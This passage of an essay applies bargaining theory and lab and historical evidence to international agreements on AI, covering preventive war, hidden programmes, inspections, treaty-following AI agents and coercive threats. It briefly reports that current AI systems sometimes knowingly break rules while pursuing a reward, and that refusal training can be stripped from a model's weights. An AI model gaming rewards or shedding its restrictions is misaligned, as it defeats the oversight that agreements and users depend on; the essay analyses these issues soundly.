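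A longer future makes the problem worse, because a single year's concessions must make up for many years of weakness. In Powell's version, the dispute never ends, and force destroys a share *d* of everything at stake. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the drop in its chance of winning. A drop of 15 percentage points is enough to trigger an attack if force destroys 13% of the value, as is a drop of just over 5 points if force destroys 5%.

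A concession can also cause the shift in power. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next dispute. Advanced chips could have the same effect. If A gives B chips in return for limits on B's AI, B may be able to demand more at the next negotiation.

In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell admits that the condition seems to require a suspiciously large shift in power. A state that sees its position weakening can often offset part of the loss by spending more on its own power. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power lock in their policies while they can. He concedes that we can learn little from this about places without strong institutions. AI might produce the sudden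 shifts that have been hard to find elsewhere, but that depends on how fast its capabilities turn into power.

Powell also notes that outside help makes a deal easier to reach, because it increases what the rising state can give immediately. In the example, B is 12 points short. If a third country gave A slightly more than 12 points on B's behalf this year, A would no longer want to attack.

### Programmes a rival can hide

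In this example, B's power grows whatever B does. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have studied what happens when a state chooses whether to build up its power and its rival may not be able to see the choice.

If A can see B start a project that would make B much stronger, A's threat of force is enough to deter B, as in Spaniel's study of weapons programmes. A strike would leave B with 4 points, and B can get at least that much over the two years without spending anything on the project.

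Secret projects are more dangerous because the threat no longer reliably deters B, and A may attack a project that does not exist. Suppose A expects 98 points this year if it waits. Next year it will get another 98 if B has no project and 58 if B does. Waiting is worth 196 or 156 in total, compared with 170 for using force now. A attacks if it is more than 65% sure that a project exists, so up to about a third of its attacks could be mistaken. If A loses only 1 point a year by using coercion, it attacks once it is 45% sure. Debs and Monteiro applied their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which followed warnings about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

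AI programmes seem especially easy to misjudge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often wrong. Inspectors who found every large data centre might still miss an algorithm that made the chips inside far more productive.

Rendall and colleagues nonetheless give reasons to doubt that this logic would lead to a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would be extremely dangerous because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either attacking the other over what looks like harmless computing.

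They do not think these reasons are conclusive. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be more likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. The race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war.

Nuclear weapons are probably the most important of these restraints, but they protect only countries that have them or can rely on an ally's. A middle power with neither would have to hope that its rivals did not take superintelligence seriously or could not find its chips.

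### A weaker state that expects to fall further behind

The weaker state can also be the one whose position is getting worse. Suppose A and B's dispute lasts ten years, with 100 points at stake each year, and A will gain a decisive advantage after the first year. A can then take everything, whatever it promised, so the most it can credibly offer B is the first year's 100 points.

If B is weak, with a 10% chance of getting its way by force, force is worth 100 − 80 = 20 points to it over the ten years. A can easily give B 20 points this year, so they can make a deal. If B is nearly A's equal, with a 40% chance, force is worth 400 − 80 = 320 points, and A cannot credibly offer that much. B then prefers to attack before A's lead grows.

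So the prospect of a decisive advantage is most likely to cause a war between near-equals. A weak state instead faces the risk that the leader will promise it a generous share of future benefits and then keep them. *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on designing AI agents to obey treaties, identifies this as an obstacle to agreements that promise lagging states a share of the gains from AI. A weak state would be wise to ask for benefits it can use immediately, even if the promised future share sounds much larger. It can also refuse to sign, but the leader may not mind much if coercion is easy.

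There is some historical reason to be cautious about models in which the declining state is the one that attacks. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that standard models predict that rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, but they list Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war. A government may expect its power to grow for a few years and still fear what its position will be in twenty.

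### When breaking an agreement pays

Even after both states sign, each has to keep finding it worthwhile to comply. Suppose cheating brings a state a one-time gain *G*, after which the agreement ends. The state was better off by *v* points a year with the agreement than without it, and it values a point next year at δ times a point today. It keeps the agreement if

*G* ≤ δ*v* / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the lasting loss, the value today of losing *v* points in every future year. For example, an agreement might give A 90 points a year and B 10, while coercion would give A 85 and B 2. If δ is 0.9, A's lasting loss is nine times its yearly gain of 5 from the agreement, or 45 points, so A will not cheat for a one-time gain smaller than that. B gains 8 points a year from the agreement, so it would need a one-time gain of more than 72 to cheat.

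If coercion becomes easier for A and gives it 89 instead of 85, the agreement gives A only 1 point a year more than coercion would. The lasting loss A would suffer by cheating falls from 45 to 9, so a fairly small immediate gain is enough to make it cheat. Easier coercion therefore weakens the agreement after it is signed, even if it did not stop A from signing.

A chance at a decisive win can lead even a patient state to break an agreement. Suppose A can secretly race for an advantage that would give it all 100 points every year and leave B unable to punish it. If A fails, the agreement ends and A goes back to 85 points a year. Leaving aside the year of the race, racing beats the agreement's 90 points a year if A has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If coercion gives A 89 points instead of 85, any chance above one in 11 is enough. Caring more about the future would not deter A,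 because the prize would last as long as the punishment.

B may be tempted too. It gets 10 points from the agreement, 2 without it and 100 if it wins the race, so it would race if its chance of winning was above about 8%. Better terms for one side make it less tempted to race but make the other side more tempted. If the agreement gave B 14 points, B's threshold would rise to about 12%, but A would keep only 86 points and would race with just a 7% chance of winning.

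*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the AI research organisation Forethought, similarly argues that a power-sharing agreement between the United States and China could sustain itself if each could observe the other's capabilities, no single violation could be decisive, and both cared enough about future cooperation. The two countries could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations before those became large.

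The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial precedent. It limited defences against nuclear missiles so that the United States and the Soviet Union both remained vulnerable, which made breaking the agreement less attractive. With AI, each state might similarly keep some way to disable the other's systems. But Forethought worries that a state could secretly build the technology for a breakout, so the other would see no small violation to punish.

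### Inspections that help an attacker

Inspections can reduce secrecy, but they can also make a state easier to attack. The transparency needed to show that a state is complying with an agreement can also reveal where its weapons are and how to destroy them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this tradeoff is the main reason arms control is so rare.

Suppose A's coercion has an 80% chance of success while B's facilities are secret. Coercion is then worth 75 points to A, so both sides prefer an agreement that gives A 80 points and B 20. A asks for inspections to check that B complies. If the inspectors learn enough to raise A's chance of success to 90%, coercion becomes worth 85 points, and A would rather attack than keep the agreement. B can foresee this and refuse inspections. A can't trust B without them, so they reach no agreement even though B was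 willing to comply.

In this example, the agreement survives if inspections raise A's chance of success by no more than 5 percentage points. If A would lose only 1 point by using coercion, instead of 5, that limit falls to 1 point. When A has little to lose from coercion, it may therefore learn enough from even a limited inspection to prefer coercion to the agreement.

How serious this is for AI depends on what inspectors need to see. The largest data centres are difficult to hide, so B might lose little by confirming where they are. It would lose more by revealing their security systems, spare power supplies or smaller reserve sites. *Treaty-Following AI* predicts that the same trade-off will affect AI security treaties. The leading state also has secrets to protect, because inspections of its models could teach a trailing state how to build better ones. But the leader would lose part of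 its advantage through such a leak, while B could lose its whole programme because of what inspections reveal.

### Signing before anyone knows who will win

One response is to make a deal early, while both sides are still unsure which will end up stronger. A state may value a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources far more than a 20% chance of having all of it.

Forethought gives an example in which either the United States or China will gain a decisive advantage. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources, and the loser keeps 1. The example assumes that each country values every tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. With even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each country as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

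On the same assumption, a country with a 20% chance of winning would value the gamble at only about 6 units, while a guaranteed 20% share would give it 2,000. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would value the gamble at about 1,600 units and would get 8,000 from a guaranteed 80% share, so both should be eager to sign.

The surplus is what remains after each side gets what its gamble is worth, and it shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

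| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

At 99%, the United States would insist on at least 91% of the resources. Forethought shows that the surplus can be expected to shrink as more information arrives, so waiting is wasteful. The leader still has some reason to hold out. The trailing side has the stronger interest in signing early, so it could offer the leader a larger share to sign now.

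These results depend heavily on how governments value resources. In the example, the United States would accept an equal split even if it had a 90% chance of winning everything, and it is hard to imagine any recent administration doing that. A government that valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first would demand 90% of the resources to give up that chance. The only gain from a deal would then be avoiding the costs of the race. Governments that care most about finishing ahead of their rival might demand even more. Both sides also have to agree on the odds. If each thinks it is winning, their demands could add up to more than the total available.

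Signing early doesn't solve the commitment problem either, because once the winner is clear, it has a strong incentive to break its promises. A temporary agreement would commit both sides to less, and Forethought points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years. But if the parties know they will renegotiate, they may race to be stronger by then. Forethought is unsure whether an agreement with such high stakes could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not.

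### Making a leader's promise believable

A state leading in AI could instead try to convince others that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could do this so that rivals would not attack it first out of fear.

They describe two difficulties. A loss that seems severe to the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made the country far more powerful. Its intentions may also change, because new leaders take office and current ones may behave differently once they can dominate everyone else.

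In the formal model, the leader may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. A promise constrains an aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. A public pledge is unlikely to carry such a penalty, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries would have lost most of their power to retaliate.

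Spending money to show good faith doesn't help if the leader pays whatever it does later. An aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack than a restrained one, so it would happily pay the same price. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that depend on the leader's later conduct. They discuss three speculative ones:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them.
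- **Active shields.** It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, and show that it had no substitutes without this restriction.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike by the United States could trigger a mechanism that disabled some of its own data centres or weapons.

Escrow seems the easiest of these to try, since governments already store assets abroad, but the penalty may be too small. If a decisive advantage were worth 1,000 points and the chips 200, an aggressive leader would accept losing the chips. It might also take them back by force. Active shields have to identify an attack correctly, and automatic degradation has to identify a first strike correctly, even when someone is trying to fool them. All three would require the United States to give up some control over its defence, which Patell and Guest consider very unlikely today.

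They are more optimistic when the rival is uncertain about the threat. Suppose the rival would lose 20 points from an early conflict and 100 from American domination. It attacks only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If it believes there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would abuse it, the overall chance is 24%. Reducing the chance of abuse to 60% lowers the overall chance to 18%, which prevents the attack. Modest measures could achieve that even if they would never convince a rival that was certain of the danger. The measures might also need to work only until the rival caught up.

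But the United States has a reason to offer this reassurance only if the rival could do it serious harm. Patell and Guest defend restraint by arguing that a war with a peer or near-peer would be very damaging to Americans. A small country that could not start such a war would have much less to offer in exchange.

### AI as the enforcer

Advanced AI might also provide the enforcement that international agreements lack. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments use AI agents that follow their instructions except when that would violate a designated treaty. If a president ordered such an agent to break an AI agreement, it would refuse. It also would not break the agreement on its own initiative, even if it thought its government would approve. This could reduce the need for intrusive inspections and make promises to share the benefits of AI harder to withdraw.

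The proposal works only if other countries can check which systems a government is using. Patell and Guest point out that someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can cheaply remove its training to refuse certain requests. A government would therefore have to prove that it had not altered the model, that it had no secret system without the restriction, and that the model would not help build an unrestricted successor. Much of the verification problem remains, although checking software might reveal less about military targets than checking buildings.

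Reliability is another weakness. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules while pursuing a reward. An agent that obeyed a treaty in nearly every test could still violate it in the unusual circumstances where compliance mattered most.

A more ambitious idea is to give AI systems control over weapons and have them punish violations of an agreement. Countries have found it hard to disarm because no one could stop a neighbour from exploiting their weakness, but an AI enforcer might follow fixed rules indefinitely. Rival governments' AI systems could inspect each other's weights or jointly train the system that would control the weapons. Forethought considers a version in which the United States and China build an impartial AI-controlled military strong enough to deter either from breaking a deal.

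In the past, a world police force strong enough to restrain great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought suggests that a jointly designed AI system could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. But inspecting a model's weights is not currently a reliable way to predict its behaviour, and one side might secretly sabotage the joint system during training. Leaders would also have to trust the system enough to give up their own means of defence.

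Timing may be an even greater obstacle. The states would need to build the enforcer before either had a decisive advantage, because afterwards the leader would have no reason to submit to it. But AI capable of enforcing a deal might arrive at about the same time as AI capable of providing that advantage. If the states built the enforcer in time, it would enforce whatever terms they had agreed on. A weak state that had accepted 10 points because its rival would lose little by coercing it could rely on getting them, but it could no longer use any strength it gained later to ask for more.

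## Laboratory experiments on bargaining with little power

In the bargaining models, a state turns down a deal only if it expects to do better without one. People also turn down deals they find insulting, and economists have measured this in laboratories since the early 1980s. Most participants are students dividing small sums of money, but an experimenter can change how much harm a refusal does and keep everything else the same, which nobody can do with real states.

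Most of these experiments build on the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, can accept or refuse, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer could keep nearly everything. However, Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that proposers offer about 40–50% of the sum on average. Responders nearly always accept that much, but they refuse most offers below 20%.

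Proposers might make these offers out of generosity or out of fear that the responder will refuse. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse the proposer's division of the money, yet many proposers still give some of it away.

### When a refusal does little harm

A weak state is usually somewhere between these two games, because it can make things worse for the stronger state, but not by much. *Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) introduced what is now called the delta game, which covers this case. If the responder refuses, each player gets the proposed share multiplied by a number δ between 0 and 1. The game is an ultimatum game when δ is 0 and a dictator game when δ is 1.

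Suppose A and B have 100 points to divide and δ is 0.9, so a refusal destroys a tenth of each share:

1. A proposes to keep 80 and give B 20.
2. If B refuses, A gets 72 and B gets 18. A has lost 8 points and B has lost 2.
3. If A had offered nothing and B had refused, A would still have 90.
4. Fear of a refusal therefore gives A no reason to offer more than 10.

In general, a proposer who cares only about money should never offer more than 1 − δ of the total. B would face the same ceiling in Fearon's arithmetic if coercion always worked and A lost 10 points by using it. But only B can trigger the loss in the delta game, whereas a state that leads in AI can start coercion itself.

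If both players cared only about money, and knew this about each other, changing δ would make no difference. Refusing would leave B poorer unless δ were 1, so B would accept almost anything. Suleiman found that changing δ affected both offers and refusals. In *Why Do People Veto?*, Güth and Kovács (2000) summarise his finding that average offers were about 50% higher when a refusal destroyed at least 80% of the money than when it destroyed 20% or nothing. Responders refused unfair offers up to a third of the time when refusing had any effect.

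Güth and Kocher take Suleiman's results to mean that a weakened power to refuse is enough to produce fair offers. That seems right when refusing destroys 80% of the money, but much less so when it destroys 20%.

Güth and Kovács then ran their own version with 80 people in Debrecen, Hungary. Each pair had 3,000 forints to divide, about $12 at the time. Responders got another $6, which they could use to buy the power to refuse an offer. They stated the most they would pay for each level of that power and the lowest offer they would accept. A randomly drawn price then determined who could buy. Responders who did not buy played the dictator game.

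| Share of the money a refusal destroys | Average offer, first round | Average minimum that responders would accept | Average price they would pay for this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 42% | $1.52 |
| Two-thirds | 28% | 44% | $2.05 |
| One-third | 25% | 44% | $2.45 |
| None | 12% | Refusal impossible | – |

(The minimums leave out responders who would pay nothing for the power in question.)

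Proposers offered less when a refusal would destroy less of the money, as the theory of coercion would predict. Responders barely changed the minimum they would accept, so when they could destroy only a third of the money, their average minimum was far above the average offer. They would also pay less for a stronger power to refuse than for a weaker one. Güth and Kovács suggest that responders expected low offers to make them angry and did not want to destroy too much in anger.

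### Who takes advantage of a weak opponent

People differ widely in ways that averages don't show. In *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) first asked 183 students in Leiden to choose between ways of dividing points with a stranger. From these choices they classed 89 students as prosocial and 71 as self-interested, and could not classify the rest. All the students then made offers to imaginary partners on how to divide 100 chips, worth about $4 in total. Half played the ultimatum game and half played with δ at 0.9.

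Prosocial students offered 48 chips on average in the ultimatum game and 45 in the weaker version, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Self-interested students cut their offers from 46 to 32, even though they thought the recipient was much less likely to accept the low offer.

The students' arithmetic was correct. A student who offers 46 keeps 54 if the offer is accepted. One who offers 32 keeps 68 if the offer is accepted and about 61 if it is refused, which is more in either case. The main argument about coercion applies the same reasoning to states that can coerce others with little loss to themselves.

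But even these students offered three times the 10 chips that fear of refusal could justify. If governments behaved this way, weaker states would do much better than Fearon's ceiling suggests. The experiment gives little reason to expect that, though, because every student got the same 10 guilders whatever they offered.

Power also affected offers when people were dividing work. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) had pairs of students in Zurich share out 300 simple sums over the internet. A refusal doubled the total to 600, and the rules for dividing them favoured one side or neither. In the version with a weak responder, a proposer might offer to do 30 sums and leave 270 to the other player. If the responder refused, the proposer would have to do 270 and the responder 330.

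Across 98 completed games, proposers who faced a weak responder made very one-sided offers more often than proposers who were weak themselves, but players donated similar amounts to the Red Cross regardless of their power. Ciampaglia and colleagues conclude that power changed how people bargained but not how much they cared about others. If so, a friendly government could still push a weak partner to accept one-sided terms.

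### Having no power at all

In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Handgraaf and colleagues used a modified ultimatum game to confirm that proposers offer less as the responder gets weaker. But they also found that offers went back up when the responder had no power at all. Proposers seemed to stop seeing the responder as an opponent and start feeling responsible for someone who depended on them. Responders didn't expect this, and preferred a little power to none.

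Suleiman's results fit this pattern. On average, his proposers gave 28% of the money to responders who had no say, more than they gave those who could destroy a fifth of it.

The Debrecen results do not fit, because powerless responders there received only 12%, the lowest average of all. In the first round they had expected 34%. One possible reason for the low offers is that these responders had money of their own. Counting that money, they ended up with about 40% of the total. Proposers may also have felt little sympathy for people who could have bought some power but did not.

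Sympathy also seems to weaken when a third player has to rely on it. Güth and Kocher describe a 1998 experiment in which a proposer split money with two other players, only one of whom could refuse the offer. Neither the proposer nor the player with that power seemed to care much about the third player. A later experiment with newspaper readers found some concern. A small country would be in a similar position to the third player if the United States and China wrote an AI agreement that only they could block.

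The evidence that people with no power get more than people with a little is mixed, even among students in experiments. A poor country with no chips could conceivably receive AI benefits as charity, while a middle power with slight leverage would have to bargain and would get less. But a government that gave up its leverage to earn sympathy could not easily get it back.

### Why weak players still refuse

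The responders in Debrecen were as demanding when they could destroy a third of the money as when they could destroy all of it, partly because a weaker refusal costs both players less. If A offers B 20 of 100 points in the ultimatum game, a refusal takes 80 from A and 20 from B. With δ at 0.9, it takes 8 from A and 2 from B. In both cases A loses four points for each point B gives up.

The less A offers, the less B loses by rejecting the offer to punish A. If A offers only 10 of 100 points, a rejection means B loses 10 and A loses 90. Similarly, a powerful state that demands nearly everything leaves the other side with little to lose by refusing.

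Coercion over AI may not work this way, since the cut-off in the chip example hurt B far more than A. *What limits escalation?* (Fellner and Güth, 2003) studies a game in which a refusal can hurt one player more than the other. After a refusal, the proposer keeps a fraction λ of their proposed share and the responder keeps 1 − λ of theirs. Suppose A offers B 20 of 100 points and B refuses. If λ is 0.9, A loses 8 points and B loses 18. If λ is 0.1, A loses 72 and B loses only 2.

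Proposers became greedier when they had less to lose from a refusal. Responders gave some weight to how much damage they could do, but they punished greed heavily no matter how much they lost by doing so. This is probably the most relevant result for AI agreements, because it suggests that a stronger state could demand more than the weaker one will tolerate, even though the weaker one has much more to lose.

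Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte (2026), in *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, reviewed 31 studies and found mixed evidence on whether feeling weak makes people accept unfair offers. In some studies, responders who saw themselves as weak accepted more of them. In others, people who felt powerless retaliated, or refused because saying yes would have meant accepting an inferior status. That last motive could also explain the refusal Salib expects from China.

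A person can also resist by destroying what the other side wants. In the power-to-take game, which Bosman and van Winden studied in 2002, one player announces what share of the other's income they will take, and the other can destroy some or all of that income before it is taken. Suppose B has 100 points and A announces that it will take 60%. If B destroys everything, it loses the 40 points it would have kept and denies A 60. If A announces 90%, B loses only 10 to deny A 90. Some participants destroyed their own income to keep it from the taker. A government that expected to lose control of its data centres might similarly destroy them, though its own citizens use them too.

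Vollstädt (2011), in *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, found that when players could keep negotiating after a refusal, unequal power led to more escalation, meaning repeated refusals that used up time and money. Encouraging the players to consider the other side's perspective didn't help. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which players turned down an unfair first offer even when they could not get as much in a later round.

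These experiments suggest that a deal can fail even when both sides know exactly how much harm a breakdown would do. A proposer may underestimate how much a weak opponent resents a low offer, or may expect a refusal and not mind it.

### Bluffs, commitments and alternatives

Weak players can also get more without refusing an offer. In the two experiments of *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, some responders deceived proposers to get better offers, and more did so when they had little power. They were mainly worried about getting a low offer. Because of such bluffs, A could not take B's word about its hidden chips.

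A responder can commit in advance to refusing anything below a certain amount. For example, a government could pass a law forbidding it to accept a ban on training its own models. Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out in 1956 that a negotiator can benefit from giving up freedom of choice in this way. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested this by letting players make such commitments before an ultimatum game. Responders used them to their advantage, but less than theory predicts.

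Even a perfect commitment to refuse gives B only as much leverage as the harm its refusal would do to A. With δ at 0.9, A could offer nothing and still keep 90 points after B refused.

A good alternative to a deal is another source of bargaining power. Chowdhury and colleagues report that responders refuse more unfair offers when they have one. According to the outside-option principle, the alternative helps only if it is good enough to use, and the 1989 experiment by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton mostly supported this. A country that could get modern chips from another supplier would gain a lot of bargaining power, while one whose only alternative was ten-year-old chips might gain none.

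### From students to governments

The equal splits in ultimatum games partly reflect where the money comes from. Experimenters usually hand it to the players, so neither has a better claim to it. When Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles, players paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Proposers then offered close to a third of the money, and hardly anyone proposed an equal split. Other researchers gave the proposer's role to whoever did better on a quiz, which also made equal splits less common.

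An American president would presumably think the United States had earned its lead in AI, so these results are a better guide than the standard game. The weaker side can feel entitled too. In one experiment that Chowdhury and colleagues review, responders who had worked for the money were more likely to refuse an unequal share. If two states each believe they earned their position, both could therefore demand more than the other thinks fair.

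Güth and Kocher also report that responders refuse fewer unfair offers if the experimenter makes them wait before answering, and more if they have to hurry. Governments usually have weeks or months to consider a proposal, so anger may affect them less than it affects students in experiments. A crisis over a rival's sudden progress in AI would shorten that time and weaken this effect. Experience is unlikely to make low offers more acceptable, because people who play the ultimatum game repeatedly become, if anything, less willing to accept them.

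The stakes are much harder to reproduce in a laboratory. In Debrecen, a responder who received an average offer and could destroy a third of the money gave up about $1 to destroy $3 of the proposer's. A government that refused a deal on AI might lose access to chips, or lose lives if the other state used force. It could reasonably accept a very unfair deal to avoid those losses.

But the people who decide for a government seldom bear most of the cost. A prime minister might lose an election by giving in to a foreign threat and win one by defying it, even if defiance made the country much poorer. A student in an experiment has no voters, ministries or companies to satisfy, and needn't worry that giving in will lead another country to make demands too.

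Researchers can add some of this context by having AI models play governments, as Adl and Williams did with negotiations over Greenland. But their experiment didn't involve AI limits, and it compared prompts with and without the possibility of American coercion, so it doesn't show how an agreement on AI would depend on how little the stronger side would lose by using coercion. A closer test would have players negotiate limits on AI and vary only what the stronger side lost if the talks failed. If the players behaved like the students in Debrecen, the stronger side would offer less as its losses shrank, the weaker side would demand about as much as before, and more of the talks would fail.

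## Statistical studies of threats, sanctions and strikes between unequal states

The earlier example assumes that A's coercion works 90% of the time. This assumption matters because B can ask for one more point for every percentage point by which A's chance of success falls. Political scientists have counted how often real threats and sanctions got states what they wanted. Their cases are about territory, weapons, trade and hostages rather than AI, and the success rate depends heavily on what each researcher counts as a success.

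### Military threats

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another take some action, such as withdrawing troops or admitting weapons inspectors, and threatened to use force if it refused. Sechser found the cases in crisis databases, case studies and histories of conflict. He left out threats made during wars, threats against rebel groups, and cases where a state had already seized what it wanted. He counted a threat as successful only if the target voluntarily did most of what the challenger asked.

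By that standard, 41% of the threats succeeded. Stronger challengers did worse than weaker ones.

| Challenger | Number of threats | Target complied fully |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50% |
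| Did not | 48 | 13% |

Sechser warns that these simple comparisons don't adjust for other differences between the cases, but later work on nuclear weapons has found a similar pattern. *Standoffs*, a chapter by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines more than 200 threats and finds that nuclear-armed states succeed no more often than others. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) puts the success rate of nuclear threats of this kind at 30%.

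Threats seem to work better when they aim to stop a state from starting something than when they aim to make it stop. Sechser cites two studies in which threats of the first kind succeeded 50% and 59% of the time. If the difference is real, a government would find it easier to deter a rival from starting a banned training run than to make it shut one down. But when a state does nothing after a threat, researchers often can't tell whether it had ever planned to act.

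A failed threat may also be followed by a successful war. Iraq rejected the American demand to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. Sechser counts the American threat as a failure. How much B can demand from A depends on how often A eventually gets its way, including by force.

*On Death Ground* (Haun 2010) comes closer to measuring that. Haun selected 116 international crises from a database, dating from 1918 to 2003, in which a great power confronted a state that it could invade and that could not threaten its survival in return. In 77 of them, the great power used threats or limited force to try to make the weaker state change something. Haun measured success in three ways and counted partial successes as successes.

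| What counts as success | Share of the 77 crises |
|---|---|
| The great power achieved its main original aims by any means, including war | 71% |
| It achieved them without a major war or an invasion | 56% |
| It achieved them with no more than a token use of force | About 40% |

Great powers therefore usually got what they wanted from weak states, but they often had to fight for it. The American record is similar. Haun's *Coercion, Survival, and War* (2015) lists 30 crises between the United States and much weaker states from 1950 to 2011. The United States achieved its main aims in 20 of them, but threats without violence failed in 13 of the 19 cases where it tried them.

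Weak states did much better when another great power protected them. During the Cold War, great powers achieved their aims in only half of their crises with weak states. The Soviet Union and China succeeded in six of 22, which Haun partly attributes to American support for their targets, such as Turkey in 1946 and Taiwan in the 1950s. A middle power that the United States or China wanted to protect could similarly hold out for better terms on AI than it could get alone.

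### Why weak states refuse

A weak state may resist a strong state's threats because giving in invites more demands. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a weak state wants a reputation for standing firm, and that a strong challenger could offset this by asking for less or paying more. But strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much the target values its reputation, so they offer too little.

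Sechser's bargaining model shows how this changes B's minimum. Suppose B would get 2 points by resisting A, as before, while a tougher state would get 8 because it would lose less in a fight. A doesn't know which kind of state it faces, and there is a 50% chance of a second, similar dispute:

1. If B gives in now, A learns that it is weak and will offer it only 2 points next time.
2. If B resists, A takes it for a tougher state and will offer it 8 points next time.
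3. Resisting therefore gains B an extra 6 points in the second dispute, worth 3 today because that dispute may never happen.
4. B now needs 2 + 3 = 5 points to give in, although it would have accepted 2 if the dispute could not recur.

If A overlooks the second dispute and offers 2, B refuses. Strong states may also fail more often because a state that would lose little in a fight has less reason to avoid risky demands, as in the earlier example of the hidden chips. In Sechser's model, such a state still expects to gain more overall than a weaker challenger would.

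Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He was confident that the Finns would not dare to fight, and barely reduced his demands. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. Finland's resistance was terrible for both sides. About 127,000 Soviet soldiers may have died, and Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had originally demanded.

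A threat also works only if the target believes that complying will end the matter. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises of restraint less so. They report supporting evidence from a survey experiment in which Americans responded to an imaginary dispute with China. Iraq's experience in 2003 suggests that targets have reason to doubt such promises. According to Haun, Saddam Hussein chose to comply with the United Nations resolution on weapons of mass destruction, and the United States invaded anyway.

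Haun nevertheless thinks that weak states refuse more because of what is being demanded than because they fear future demands. In his view, they refuse when giving in would threaten the state's survival, the government's control or the leader's hold on power. In February 1991, Saddam was willing to withdraw from Kuwait over three weeks, but President George H. W. Bush gave him 48 hours. Leaving that quickly would have meant abandoning heavy weapons, exposing Iraq's southern border and looking weak to domestic opponents. Saddam refused, and the revolts that followed the war suggest he had good reason to worry about those opponents.

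Haun tested both explanations on his 77 crises. The survival explanation correctly predicted the success or failure of coercion in 66% of them. The explanation based on future demands was right in 43% of the 67 crises to which it applied. Haun could not observe whether a weak state expected more demands, so he used a rough substitute, which was whether the great power had deployed enough forces to back them up. He also allowed for nine states that faced a threat to their survival but had no means of resisting. Without that allowance, the survival explanation would be right 55% of the time, so his test favours it only modestly.

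A limit on training runs would leave a government in power and its borders intact, so Haun's argument implies that many weak states would accept one under pressure. But a government that expected superintelligence to give its rival a decisive advantage could see the same limit as a threat to its survival. The belief that would make A most willing to use force could therefore also make B most determined to resist.

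### Can a threat be too cheap?

According to the bargaining models, a stronger state that loses little by using coercion should get better terms. In *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that losing little can also make the state's threats less effective. The United States has made force less painful for itself by using drones, contractors, precision weapons and an all-volunteer army, and by borrowing to pay for wars. If a state risks little by making a threat, the target learns little about how much the state cares, and may expect a few bombs and then nothing more.

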